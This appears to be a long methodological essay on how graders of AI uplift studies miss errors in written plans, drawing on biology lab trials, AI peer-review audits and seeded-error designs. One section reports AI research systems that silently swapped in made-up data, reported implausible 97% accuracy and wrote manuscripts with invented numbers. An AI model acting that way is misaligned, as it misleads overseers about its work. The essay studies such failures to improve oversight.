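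A workable plan can fail because the person carrying it out makes mistakes. Suppose half of all plans are workable, and a novice who follows a workable plan succeeds 40% of the time. Out of 100 plans, 50 fail because they can't work and 30 fail although they could have. After one failure, the chance that the plan was workable drops only from 50% to 38% (30/80). If an expert who succeeds with 95% of workable plans had made the attempt, it would have dropped to 5%. A success can also mislead. For example, a cook who lets the milk cool for longer than the recipe says, without reporting it, can make a bad recipe look good. Execution therefore tests a plan best when skilled people follow it closely and record every change they make.

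### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came close to these conditions with research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, 49 researchers had written ideas for new ways to prompt them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated others. Expert reviewers scored the ideas without knowing where they came from. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI system's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of them an idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the idea's source.

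| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas on paper | Human ideas on paper | AI ideas after execution | Human ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each idea counted once. Si and colleagues find significant differences in favour of the human ideas on three measures if they count each of the 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent. The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly further on every measure. Their effectiveness score dropped by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for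 the human ideas (p = 0.003). The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

The AI ideas led by 1.17 points on effectiveness when judged on paper but trailed by 0.66 points after people carried them out. Amazon's team required a difference of at least one point on a similar scale, so the lead on paper would have been large enough to matter in an uplift study.

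Reviewers of the ideas often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Almost all reviewers who saw results took the method's actual performance into account. They also noticed design weaknesses that reviewers of the ideas had almost entirely overlooked. Some projects compared the new method only with very simple alternatives, used different measures from earlier work or needed too much computing power.

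A careful reader could have spotted some of these problems in the proposal, such as a missing comparison, but finding out that a plausible method makes no difference required trying it. The fall in scores therefore reflects both errors that graders missed and results they couldn't have known in advance, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

The study also doesn't show that fluent writing caused the high scores on paper. Reviewers gave some of the credit to ambitious promises. Six of the AI ideas proposed evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer praised one of these proposals as a possible major contribution. The researchers replaced these evaluations with cheaper automatic ones. However, when Si and colleagues left those six ideas out, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

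Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The people who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours versus 113 for human ideas, but they reported knowing the topic better. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. People made about three changes per project, to details such as the choice of dataset, and none altered the proposed method.

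The result is only indirect evidence of how much graders exaggerate uplift, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, it worked without a human partner, and a mediocre research method still produces a paper, whereas a fatal error in an attack plan leaves nothing. But the study scored the same ideas before and after execution, which none of the published uplift trials described so far has done with attack plans. Most of the scores given before execution were only weakly related to those given afterwards. The AI ideas that excited reviewers most on paper tended to excite them less after execution.

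### What the final document leaves out

Carrying out a plan helps a grader less if the grader then sees only another polished document. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test of the AI Scientist, a system that runs research projects from idea to finished paper. Five of the system's 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The failed experiments were obvious, but a reader would have had to check the numbers in the manuscripts to find the errors.

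Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, asked a later version of the AI Scientist and a similar system to do research on an invented puzzle about rows of coloured shapes. The systems sometimes replaced the data they had been given with a smaller or made-up set and didn't mention it in the papers they wrote. In one condition, described in an earlier report of the work (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the researchers mislabelled 30% of the test items, so a sound method should have scored about 70%. The later version of the AI Scientist reported more than 97% in two runs.

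Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model acting as an auditor could tell flawed projects from sound ones. It followed written rules for each kind of flaw, and no human reviewers took part. Half of the projects contained the flaw in question, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of what the system had done.

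In the 2025 version of the study, which reported slightly lower accuracy, the auditor given only the manuscript flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its objections barely helped distinguish the two. With the records, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects but still wrongly flagged about 30% of the sound ones.

These rates don't apply to human specialists, who might do better or worse. The researchers also planted some of the flaws and wrote the auditor's rules for flaws they already knew about. But the basic problem affects human readers too, because even a perfect reader can't tell that data was replaced if the manuscript never mentions it. Written plans have similar gaps. Someone who reads "Rest the pot for ten minutes" can't tell whether the writer measured the cooling time, copied it from a recipe for a much smaller pot or accepted a model's guess, though the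 writer's notes or chat history might show which.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a study in which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. Of the 153 participants, 77 had the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work with non-hazardous materials on five tasks that together modelled a more demanding procedure. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

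Staff mixed the samples from both arms and tested whether each met the standard, without knowing which arm it came from. Nobody graded the participants' writing, so its fluency couldn't bias the results.

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) succeeded in all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. Many people had expected the models to help more. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasts were that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would succeed.

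With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI arm succeeded compared with 55% of the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that staff tracked. Active Site then pooled all five tasks in an analysis it designed after seeing the results. It estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

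The Los Alamos pilot is consistent with ChatGPT giving novices a modest benefit or none. Four of the five novices with ChatGPT finished their task within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. One more success in the group without ChatGPT would have made the results equal, and an expert helped participants who got stuck.

Trying a model's advice may make people trust it less. In Active Site's surveys, people in the AI arm became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm, who could not try the models' advice, became more convinced that it would have helped.

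### A lenient rule that hid wrong choices

The obvious explanation for the low completion rates was a lack of hands-on skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A model might give a novice perfect instructions that the novice lacked the skill to carry out.

One of the core tasks seemed to support this. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose materials from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task. If 56 people had the right materials and 44 of them failed, most of the failures apparently began during the bench work.

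In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks, which recorded the items each person used in their last attempt. They found that the original rule had been lenient. Many participants had requested several items, and the rule counted them as correct if the right ones were anywhere among them.

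| People in the AI arm | Original coding | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong materials | 4 | 27 |
| Right materials, wrong method | Not counted | 4 |
| Could have succeeded | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have | 21% | 41% |

A cooking test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a novice has to choose an ingredient to turn milk into yoghurt, and takes live yoghurt, baker's yeast and vinegar from the shelf. An observer sees the live yoghurt in the basket and records a correct choice. At home, the novice stirs in the yeast instead, and the milk doesn't set. The observer believes the ingredients were right, so he blames the novice's technique.

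The original coding seemed to attribute 44 failures to poor hands-on skill. In 27 of them, the person had used the wrong materials or the wrong method and would have failed even with perfect technique. The lenient rule had left these fatal errors out of the record, so poor hands-on skill was the most natural remaining explanation. Only the other 17 people failed after making choices that could have worked.

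These wrong choices also persisted more than one might expect. Participants had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, could get samples tested within a day, and could ask a model what had gone wrong. The notebook figures describe their last attempts, after any repairs, and 27 of the 60 were still using the wrong materials. For people who had a model and plenty of feedback, this error was more like the yeast from baked bread than the nutrient tablet that no shop sells.

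The 41% rate is an upper estimate of how often this group would have succeeded at the bench if everyone had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people who chose wrongly might have made other mistakes later. Those who chose well may also have been more careful workers, in which case their success rate would be too high to apply to the rest. It is also unclear how far the models were to blame, because the transcripts show that they often gave incorrect advice but also that some participants asked poorly worded questions.

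None of this changes the trial's main result. The laboratory tests found the same 12 successes in this task, and the same four and five people in the two arms completed all three tasks. The lenient rule affected only the diagnosis of why people failed. It also leaves open which arm made more fatal choices. Active Site had found that both arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but a request doesn't show what a person finally used.

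### Why written tests and the laboratory seem to disagree

Novices with AI did much better on written tests than the Active Site result would suggest. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With language models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they outscored experts who had only the internet. Most of the question sets had fixed answers, so fluent writing could have little effect on the marks.

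The two studies conflict less than their headline figures do. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical article about the study that used written questions, gives the accuracy behind its ratio as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published one presumably reflects a statistical adjustment.) A gain of 12 percentage points produces a large ratio because the starting point is so low. The AI arm's lead in growing cells was similar, at 13.5 points, but the ratio was only 1.25. If novices with AI still got about five out of six written questions wrong, it is less surprising that 27 of 60 chose the wrong materials in the laboratory.

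If the models had made people 4.16 times as likely to complete the three core tasks, about 21 people in the AI arm would have done so, but only four did. Possible explanations for the remaining difference are a lack of hands-on skill, the weakness of 2025 models, differences between the tasks, small samples and lenient grading. The available data can separate some of these explanations.

Small samples probably don't explain all of the difference. The plausible range for the typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the range for the written tests begins at 2.63. Chance could hardly produce such a difference if the true ratios were equal, though one ratio measures success at tasks and the other accuracy on questions. The written result is also limited in one respect, because only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Another 47 people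 with technical backgrounds did the computer tasks.

Both studies used models of the same 2025 generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models' weakness can't explain why the studies differ. But it may well explain part of the failure in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle low-quality prompts much better. If all 31 people who used the wrong materials or method had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the rate of 41%, about 13 more would have completed that task, roughly doubling the AI arm's successes from 12 to 25 out of 77 people. This calculation is optimistic, and only a new trial with current models could show how many novices would finish.

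Hands-on skill is a real obstacle but a smaller one than it first appeared. For the 17 people who made workable choices and still failed, something went wrong after the choice. The cause may have been clumsy technique, bad advice about a later step, or a detail they misread. The notebook counts separate the choice from what followed, but they can't distinguish among these later causes. Novices also fell short on written tests, which involve no equipment. Language models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so the novices were failing to get, recognise or accept some of the right answers.

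No group of novices did the same task both in writing and at the bench, so the effect of the tasks themselves cannot be isolated. Written tests are also scored question by question, while the laboratory result required three successes, so someone who gets two of three right scores 67% on a test but counts as a failure in the trial.

Lenient grading explains none of the difference in results, because neither the fixed answers nor the laboratory measurements depended on a grader's generosity. It does explain why the laboratory result looked like a problem of manual skill. If the trial had stopped at written plans, graders using a rubric item such as "The plan includes the right materials" would have passed 56 of those 60 people, provided their plans listed everything they requested, and no failed experiment would have prompted anyone to recheck them.

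## Grading methods built around the search for errors

Graders have to find a plan's errors by reading, because there is no failed experiment to prompt them to recheck it. They may not look for errors at all if they only have to read the plan and rate it, so requiring them to list errors before giving a score makes them at least try.

### Checking a plan item by item

A flawed version of the plan for growing baker's yeast lists 2 grams of sugar instead of 20, adds the yeast under "Preparing the culture", boils the full jar a page later under "Sterilising the vessel", and omits any mention of air. A grader who goes by overall impression sees familiar ingredients, sensible temperatures and clear headings, and might give the plan 7 out of 10.

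An error-hunting grader first lists every material, every quantity and everything each step depends on. Listing the dependencies helps the grader catch omissions. For example, yeast multiplies well only if it is alive and has sugar, nitrogen, air and warmth, so the grader checks that the plan provides for each of these. The grader then checks every entry against a source, such as a published protocol or a calculation.

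| What the yeast needs | What the plan supplies | What the source gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be alive | Dried yeast, boiled after it goes in | Boiling kills yeast | Fails |
| Sugar | 2 grams per litre | 20 grams per litre | A tenth of the amount needed |
| Nitrogen | A teaspoon of winemakers' nutrient | The same | Sound |
| Air | Nothing | A steady supply | Missing |
| Warmth | 30 °C | About 30 °C | Sound |

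The grader then names the first step that would fail, which is the boil. A colleague can check that claim in a minute but can't check a bare score of 3. Next, the grader rates how serious each error is for the plan's goal. All three are fatal for someone who wants enough yeast to raise a loaf. The grader gives the overall score last, so that an early impression is less likely to influence the checks.

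Rating severity separately from finding errors is useful because a reader can fail at either. In *PHYSDOX*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to sort plans for measuring heartbeats, muscle activity and other body signals into valid, slightly flawed and fatally flawed. Two annotators then studied 76 fatally flawed plans that the best-performing setup had failed to label as fatal. In 41, the model had missed the problem, and in 35 it had identified the problem but understated its severity.

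The most direct evidence that such instructions help comes from AI reviewers. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave Claude Code, an AI agent that can read files and run programs, either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or about 6,000 words of instructions on hunting for four kinds of error. The long instructions raised its detection rate from 29% to 61% on the astrophysics papers and from 34% to 73% on the machine learning papers. In the astrophysics runs, the agent wrote 21 scripts to check numbers with the long instructions and none with the short request, although it had the same tools both times.

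The long instructions barely helped GPT-5.5 working without tools, which found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61.3% with the long instructions. People may also gain less than Claude Code did, since trained reviewers in the BMJ trial found only slightly more errors than untrained ones.

Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewing system, Skepthical, which has to open the papers a text cites. On astrophysics it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while Claude Code found 27% even with the long instructions. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers but never did. On machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, Skepthical had no such advantage. Most of the errors that Skepthical's citation and number checks missed were in statements it had never selected for checking. A grading form should therefore require an entry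 and a source for every quantity, because a grader who chooses what to check may skip a number that is wrong.

### What a thorough search costs

Claude Code took about six times as long with the long instructions and cost about five times as much. If a plan has 60 entries and a human grader takes three minutes to check each one, a single reading takes three hours. Having two technical readers check each of Amazon's 700 or so plans would take about 4,200 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

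A longer search also produces more false alarms, particularly if graders know what to look for but not how to confirm it. Zubeldia and colleagues tried a 471-word checklist that brought most of the gain in detection. But on clean copies of the astrophysics papers, 17–27% of the complaints that single models made with the checklist were clearly false, compared with 3–6% with the full instructions. On machine learning papers, the two sets of instructions did about equally badly. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in one field and 67% in the other.

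Graders who search for errors are more likely to wrongly fail long plans, which have more entries to check. If a grader mistakes 1% of sound entries for fatal errors, a workable plan with 30 entries passes 74% of the time, but one with 120 entries passes only 30% of the time. AI help tends to make plans longer, so a careful search could lead graders to give the AI arm lower scores because of length, which would hide real uplift.

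A second grader can remove most of these false alarms by checking only the entries that the first grader called fatal. If the second grader wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, the false-alarm rate per entry drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the plan with 120 entries avoids a false alarm 89% of the time. The second check is quick because the first grader has already named the step and the reason, but it doesn't catch errors that the first grader missed.

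Graders also need to keep searching after they find the first error. Radiologists have long reported that finding one abnormality in an image makes a reader more likely to miss another, and Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review similar results from laboratory experiments. The original explanation was that people stop looking too soon, but Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report that tests of that idea have given mixed results. Some of the effect may also come from the way it is usually calculated. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this calculation is biased, and when they corrected it, the effect in two of their own data sets was no longer significant.

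Stopping early does no harm when a grader only has to pass or fail a plan, but it matters in a trial that counts failures, as Anthropic's did with its 18 critical-failure gates. A grader who stops looking after the sixth failure will undercount most in the plans with the most failures.

### Plans with known errors

A study can measure how many errors its graders miss by giving them seeded plans, in which the organisers have placed errors on purpose. The organisers should start with a plan that someone has carried out successfully, so they know it works. They can then write a correct version and a flawed one, for example with the wrong amount of sugar, and put each into both fluent and plain wording, which makes four versions. Each grader reads only one, because anyone who saw two would notice what had changed.

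The following scores are invented, on the assumption that a grader who finds the error gives the plan a 1 and a grader who misses it scores the plan as if it were sound.

| Version | Graders who find the error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 grams of sugar, fluent | – | 8.0 |
| 20 grams of sugar, plain | – | 7.0 |
| 2 grams of sugar, fluent | 40% | 5.2 |
| 2 grams of sugar, plain | 50% | 4.0 |

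The flawed versions give the detection rate, which is 45% overall, and the sound versions would show how often graders report errors that aren't there. The fluency bias is 1.0 point for the sound plan and 1.2 points for the flawed one. Because the graders also record what they find, the organisers can split the 1.2 points by cause. If fluent wording had not affected detection, half of the graders would have found the error in the fluent version too, and its average score would have been 4.5. So 0.5 points come from graders liking the fluent text better, and the other 0.7 come from graders missing the error because of the fluent wording.

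Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested AI reviewers on matched versions of 133 research papers. They made 391 versions with broken reasoning, for example by claiming causation where the paper had found only a correlation, and 540 with only surface changes, such as to spelling or layout. They also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, which confirmed that their measurements could detect when a reviewer noticed the flaw. A study of human graders could check its measurements in the same way by telling a few graders where the error is.

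AI models made these edits, and people checked samples of them. The checkers judged that 90% of the edits meant to damage a paper's reasoning did so, but they often disagreed about individual cases. With a physical procedure, the organisers can settle such disagreements by carrying out the flawed version. For example, a jar with 2 grams of sugar would show within two days whether the error is fatal. They can't do this with an attack plan, which is a good reason to plant errors in harmless laboratory procedures that demand similar skills.

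When two versions of a plan differ only in wording, the plain one needs to be checked for clarity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that a score that changes while the content stays the same shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but the higher-scoring version may simply be clearer. If the plain yeast plan is so muddled that nobody can tell when the yeast goes in, the fluent version deserves its higher score. One test is to have someone who hasn't seen the original write out the steps and quantities from each version. If the two lists match, the plain version is clear enough.

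Setting the difficulty of planted errors also takes some experimentation. The errors that Litvak (2026) first planted in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were too easy for AI models to catch, and making them harder required deleting text as well as changing it. In the machine learning papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, reviewers caught 71% of the general errors labelled subtle, such as typos and repeated words, but only 45% of those labelled clear, such as a method that didn't match the results. Organisers should therefore measure how visible each error is rather than rely on their own labels. They also need several kinds of error, including omissions, because graders may be good at finding one kind and poor at finding another.

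About 100 independent readings of flawed plans would be enough to estimate a basic detection rate to within ten percentage points either way. Measuring the effect of fluency would take far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, a study would need nearly 400 readings of each wording. That is almost 800 readings in total, or about 12 for each of the 67 experts in Amazon's trial.

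### Why graders miss flaws they seldom meet

Psychologists have studied missed errors most closely in searches of images, such as X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport security staff also miss more targets when targets are rare, despite their training. One reason is that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" may start to give that answer faster.

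Fatally flawed plans are common in uplift studies, but any particular flaw may be rare. Suppose a grader has read forty plans for growing yeast, and all of them started with a packet of dried yeast. The forty-first starts with baked bread, in which the yeast is dead, but by then the grader has probably stopped checking where the yeast comes from. A form with an entry for "living yeast" reminds the grader to check each time, though a grader who has answered yes forty times may tick the box without looking.

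Graders never learn whether they were right, which weakens the comparison with image searches. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study in which volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they got feedback, they were more reluctant to report dangerous lesions if those were rare. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can push judgments in either direction. Graders who seldom see a certain flaw might therefore start to see it in sound plans, or they might become more reluctant to report it, and experiments on images can't settle which.

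Attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments with seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. The only one that increased detection was a series of short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Seeded plans are therefore a good way to measure graders, but there is less reason to expect their presence alone to keep graders alert.

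Each flaw should appear about as often in the seeded plans as in the real ones, or the detection rate may not apply to the real plans. *Great expectations* concludes that small differences in initial instructions have a major effect on a search when searchers get no feedback. A study could therefore give all graders the same instructions and tell them at the outset that a few plans are tests, without saying which. If each of Amazon's 67 experts had been given two seeded plans among their forty or so, the trial would have had 134 test readings, enough for a rough detection rate but far too few to measure the effect of fluency.

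### Rewriting every plan in one plain template

A study could tell graders to ignore style, but AI graders don't reliably follow such instructions. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had two AI models grade answers in a formal version and in versions with slang, grammar mistakes or non-native phrasing, with instructions not to penalise any of these. The models still gave essays in informal language 1.9 and 1.2 points less out of 10 than the formal originals. Style made almost no difference to grades for programming and little for mathematics. The models were already old, and informality might count as a real fault in an essay. Still, the contrast between subjects suggests that style may affect a rating of a plan's overall feasibility, which is more like an essay grade, more than it affects the grading of a question about the temperature of the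 jar, which is more like mathematics.

The alternative is to remove the style before grading. A rewriter, a person or an AI model, puts each plan into the same template, with numbered steps, a list of quantities and no introductions or reassurances. Graders then can't reward good prose. They also can't recognise AI writing by its style, as the programmers in Kabir's study did, which improves the blinding.

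The rewriter may change the plan. A rewriter who knows that yeast broth contains 20 grams of sugar may take "2 grams" for a typing mistake and correct it. One who sorts the steps under standard headings may unknowingly repair a fatal error by moving the boil to before the yeast is added. An AI model may introduce an error by turning "somewhere warm" into "60 °C", which is hot enough to kill yeast. A template with a line for "air supply" makes a missing pump obvious, provided the rewriter leaves the line blank. Rewriting can also remove useful doubts, such as "2 grams, I think", which show the grader which numbers to check.

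Errors of this kind may be more common in one arm than the other, because rewriters can copy much of a tidy document but have to interpret messy notes. If they repaired 15% of the fatal errors in messy plans and 2% of those in tidy ones, and most messy plans came from the control arm, that arm would get help from the rewriters that it did not get from the internet.

To measure how rewriting changes a plan's errors, the organisers can rewrite plans seeded with known errors, count how many survive and look for new ones. They should count separately for messy and tidy originals. For the real plans, a second person who doesn't know the purpose of the study can compare every quantity and the order of the steps before and after rewriting. If the content has survived, the organisers can then estimate the fluency bias in the trial's own plans by having some graders score the original and others the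 rewritten version, since the remaining difference in scores comes from presentation.

### Estimating the errors that two graders missed

When nobody knows how many errors a plan contains, two independent graders can provide an estimate. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second grader found 6 of the first grader's 12 errors, or half of them. If they also found half of all the errors in the plan, and that half is 10, the plan must contain 20:

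estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain unfound. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate depends on all errors being equally easy to find, and they are not. Suppose the plan really has 30 errors, 10 of them too well hidden for either grader to find. The graders would produce the same two lists, so the estimate would still be 20, and they would expect to have missed 4 errors when they had missed 14. In the yeast plan, the missing pump could be one of those 10 if both graders are home brewers.

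Even if every error can be found, the estimated total will be too low when some errors are easy for both graders and others are hard for both, because the easy ones increase the overlap between the two lists. The estimate can be checked against figures from Zubeldia and colleagues, where the number of planted errors is known. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 planted errors, and Claude Code with the long instructions found 108. The published correlation between their finds implies that about 87 errors were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155 errors. That is 22 too few, and it implies that the two systems together missed about 9 errors, when they missed 31.

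For numerical errors alone, the estimate is very close to the true total. Skepthical found 36 of the 45 errors and Claude Code found 41. The correlation between their results was close to zero, which implies that both found about 33 of the same errors and gives an estimated total of about 45. Two graders who search in different ways probably give a better estimate than two with the same training and habits, because they are less likely to miss the same errors.

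False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If two entries on each list are not errors, and none of these appears on both lists, the correct calculation is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 errors instead of 20. Someone therefore has to confirm the entries first and decide when two complaints describe the same error, for example when one grader writes "too little sugar" and the other writes "the yeast will starve".

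The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. If one grader finds 12 errors and another finds 10, the estimated total is 17 if they have 7 errors in common and 30 if they have 4. A plan with one or two fatal errors has too few for this method, so a study would have to pool the lists from many plans. Even then, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

### AI models as error finders

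An AI model is an appealing additional reader because it can check a plan in minutes for less than a dollar. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the benefit came from combining different systems.

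No system found the other seven errors, all of which were omissions, like the missing air pump. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed these seven errors, which shows the limit of the two-grader estimate.

The study did not measure false alarms, which could be numerous. One setup of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been valid, because the original papers had their own faults, but an expert would have to read about 70 comments per paper to find out. Combining systems to reach 93 would multiply that work. Litvak also checked only some of the planted errors and matches by hand.

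The tests in *PHYSDOX* are closer to plan grading because they involve judging whether a procedure could work. They include 683 plans that experts had labelled valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. Liu and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it catches, and macro-F1 is the average over the three labels. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores 30.5. The highest score from six models, used in four different ways, was 53.0. A simple search for telltale words, tuned using the correct labels, scored 43.0.

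The models tended to assume that a complete procedure would work. One plan described a radar system for monitoring heartbeat and breathing, with suitable equipment, signal processing and clinical comparisons, but put a 5-millimetre aluminium plate between the radar and the person. Radar can't pass through the plate, so none of the later steps could succeed. A model missed this flaw, much as a grader might accept the plan that grows yeast from baked bread. Models trailed experts by 50 percentage points on the least explicit kinds of constraint and by 24 points on the most explicit.

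False alarms were common here too, with the models rejecting on average about 21% of the valid plans as slightly or fatally flawed. GPT-5.5 caught the largest share of the fatally flawed plans, 84%, but its macro-F1 was only 38.5 because it was poor at telling them from the rest. When three runs of the same model gave the same label, that label was right 80% of the time, compared with 46% when the runs didn't all agree. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current detection rates are probably higher, but confirming this would require testing the current models on seeded plans.

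Graders who see an AI model's list of errors before they search may only check that list and miss whatever the model missed. If they search first, the model's list adds to what they found, and both lists can go into the two-grader estimate. Using a different model from the one participants had would also make sense, since a model that includes a false premise in a plan may fail to catch it when checking the plan.

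### AI models as graders

Finding an error and lowering the score for it are separate abilities. Dycke and Gurevych compared AI reviews of papers with broken reasoning against reviews of papers with only surface changes. None of the 12 automatic reviewers showed a significant difference in scores, in the share of positive comments or in the number of comments about soundness. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones clearly find more errors. But Zubeldia and colleagues counted any mention of the planted error as a success, and a review can mention a fatal error and still recommend the paper. A study that uses AI to find errors should therefore set a rule for how each confirmed error changes the score, rather than ask the model for an overall rating.

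In RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automated grader that uses rubrics to score AI-written instructions for common laboratory techniques. Early tests suggested that it scored as well as human experts, but they want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also found it hard to write rubrics that account for the order of steps. If a rubric gives one point for adding the yeast and another for boiling the liquid, a plan that does them in the wrong order still gets both points.

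Matching human experts is also a limited achievement if the experts miss most hidden errors. Anthropic sensibly advises developers to calibrate automatic graders against experts' labels and to report how well the two agree. But the labels should come from plans whose errors are known, or the grader will repeat the experts' mistakes.

A related problem affects the automated design test. Designs passed by meeting a fixed set of criteria, but Anthropic is increasingly concerned that passing is a poor indicator of whether a design would work in practice, and it plans to drop the test from future reports. An automatic grader, unlike a human one, applies its criteria the same way every time, but this doesn't help if a design can meet them all and still fail.

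AI models seem better suited to checking a grader's comments against a list of known errors than to judging them without one. When Zubeldia and colleagues had three AI judges decide whether a review mentioned a planted error, the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher. When the judges had to decide without a list whether a complaint about a clean paper was valid, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Using AI judges for the first task could make seeded-plan studies much cheaper, because the organisers would not have to read hundreds of graders' reports. On the one paper where a person repeated the judges' work, the person and the judges agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges credited a reviewer with finding an error and the person did not, so a study that relied on them might slightly overstate its graders' detection rate.

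## When missed errors inflate measured uplift and when they mask it

Suppose graders are tested on plans seeded with deliberate errors and pass 30% of those that would fail. That rate alone doesn't show whether a trial's measured uplift is too high or too low. The direction of the error also depends on how many plans in each arm would work and whether graders are equally lenient toward both arms.

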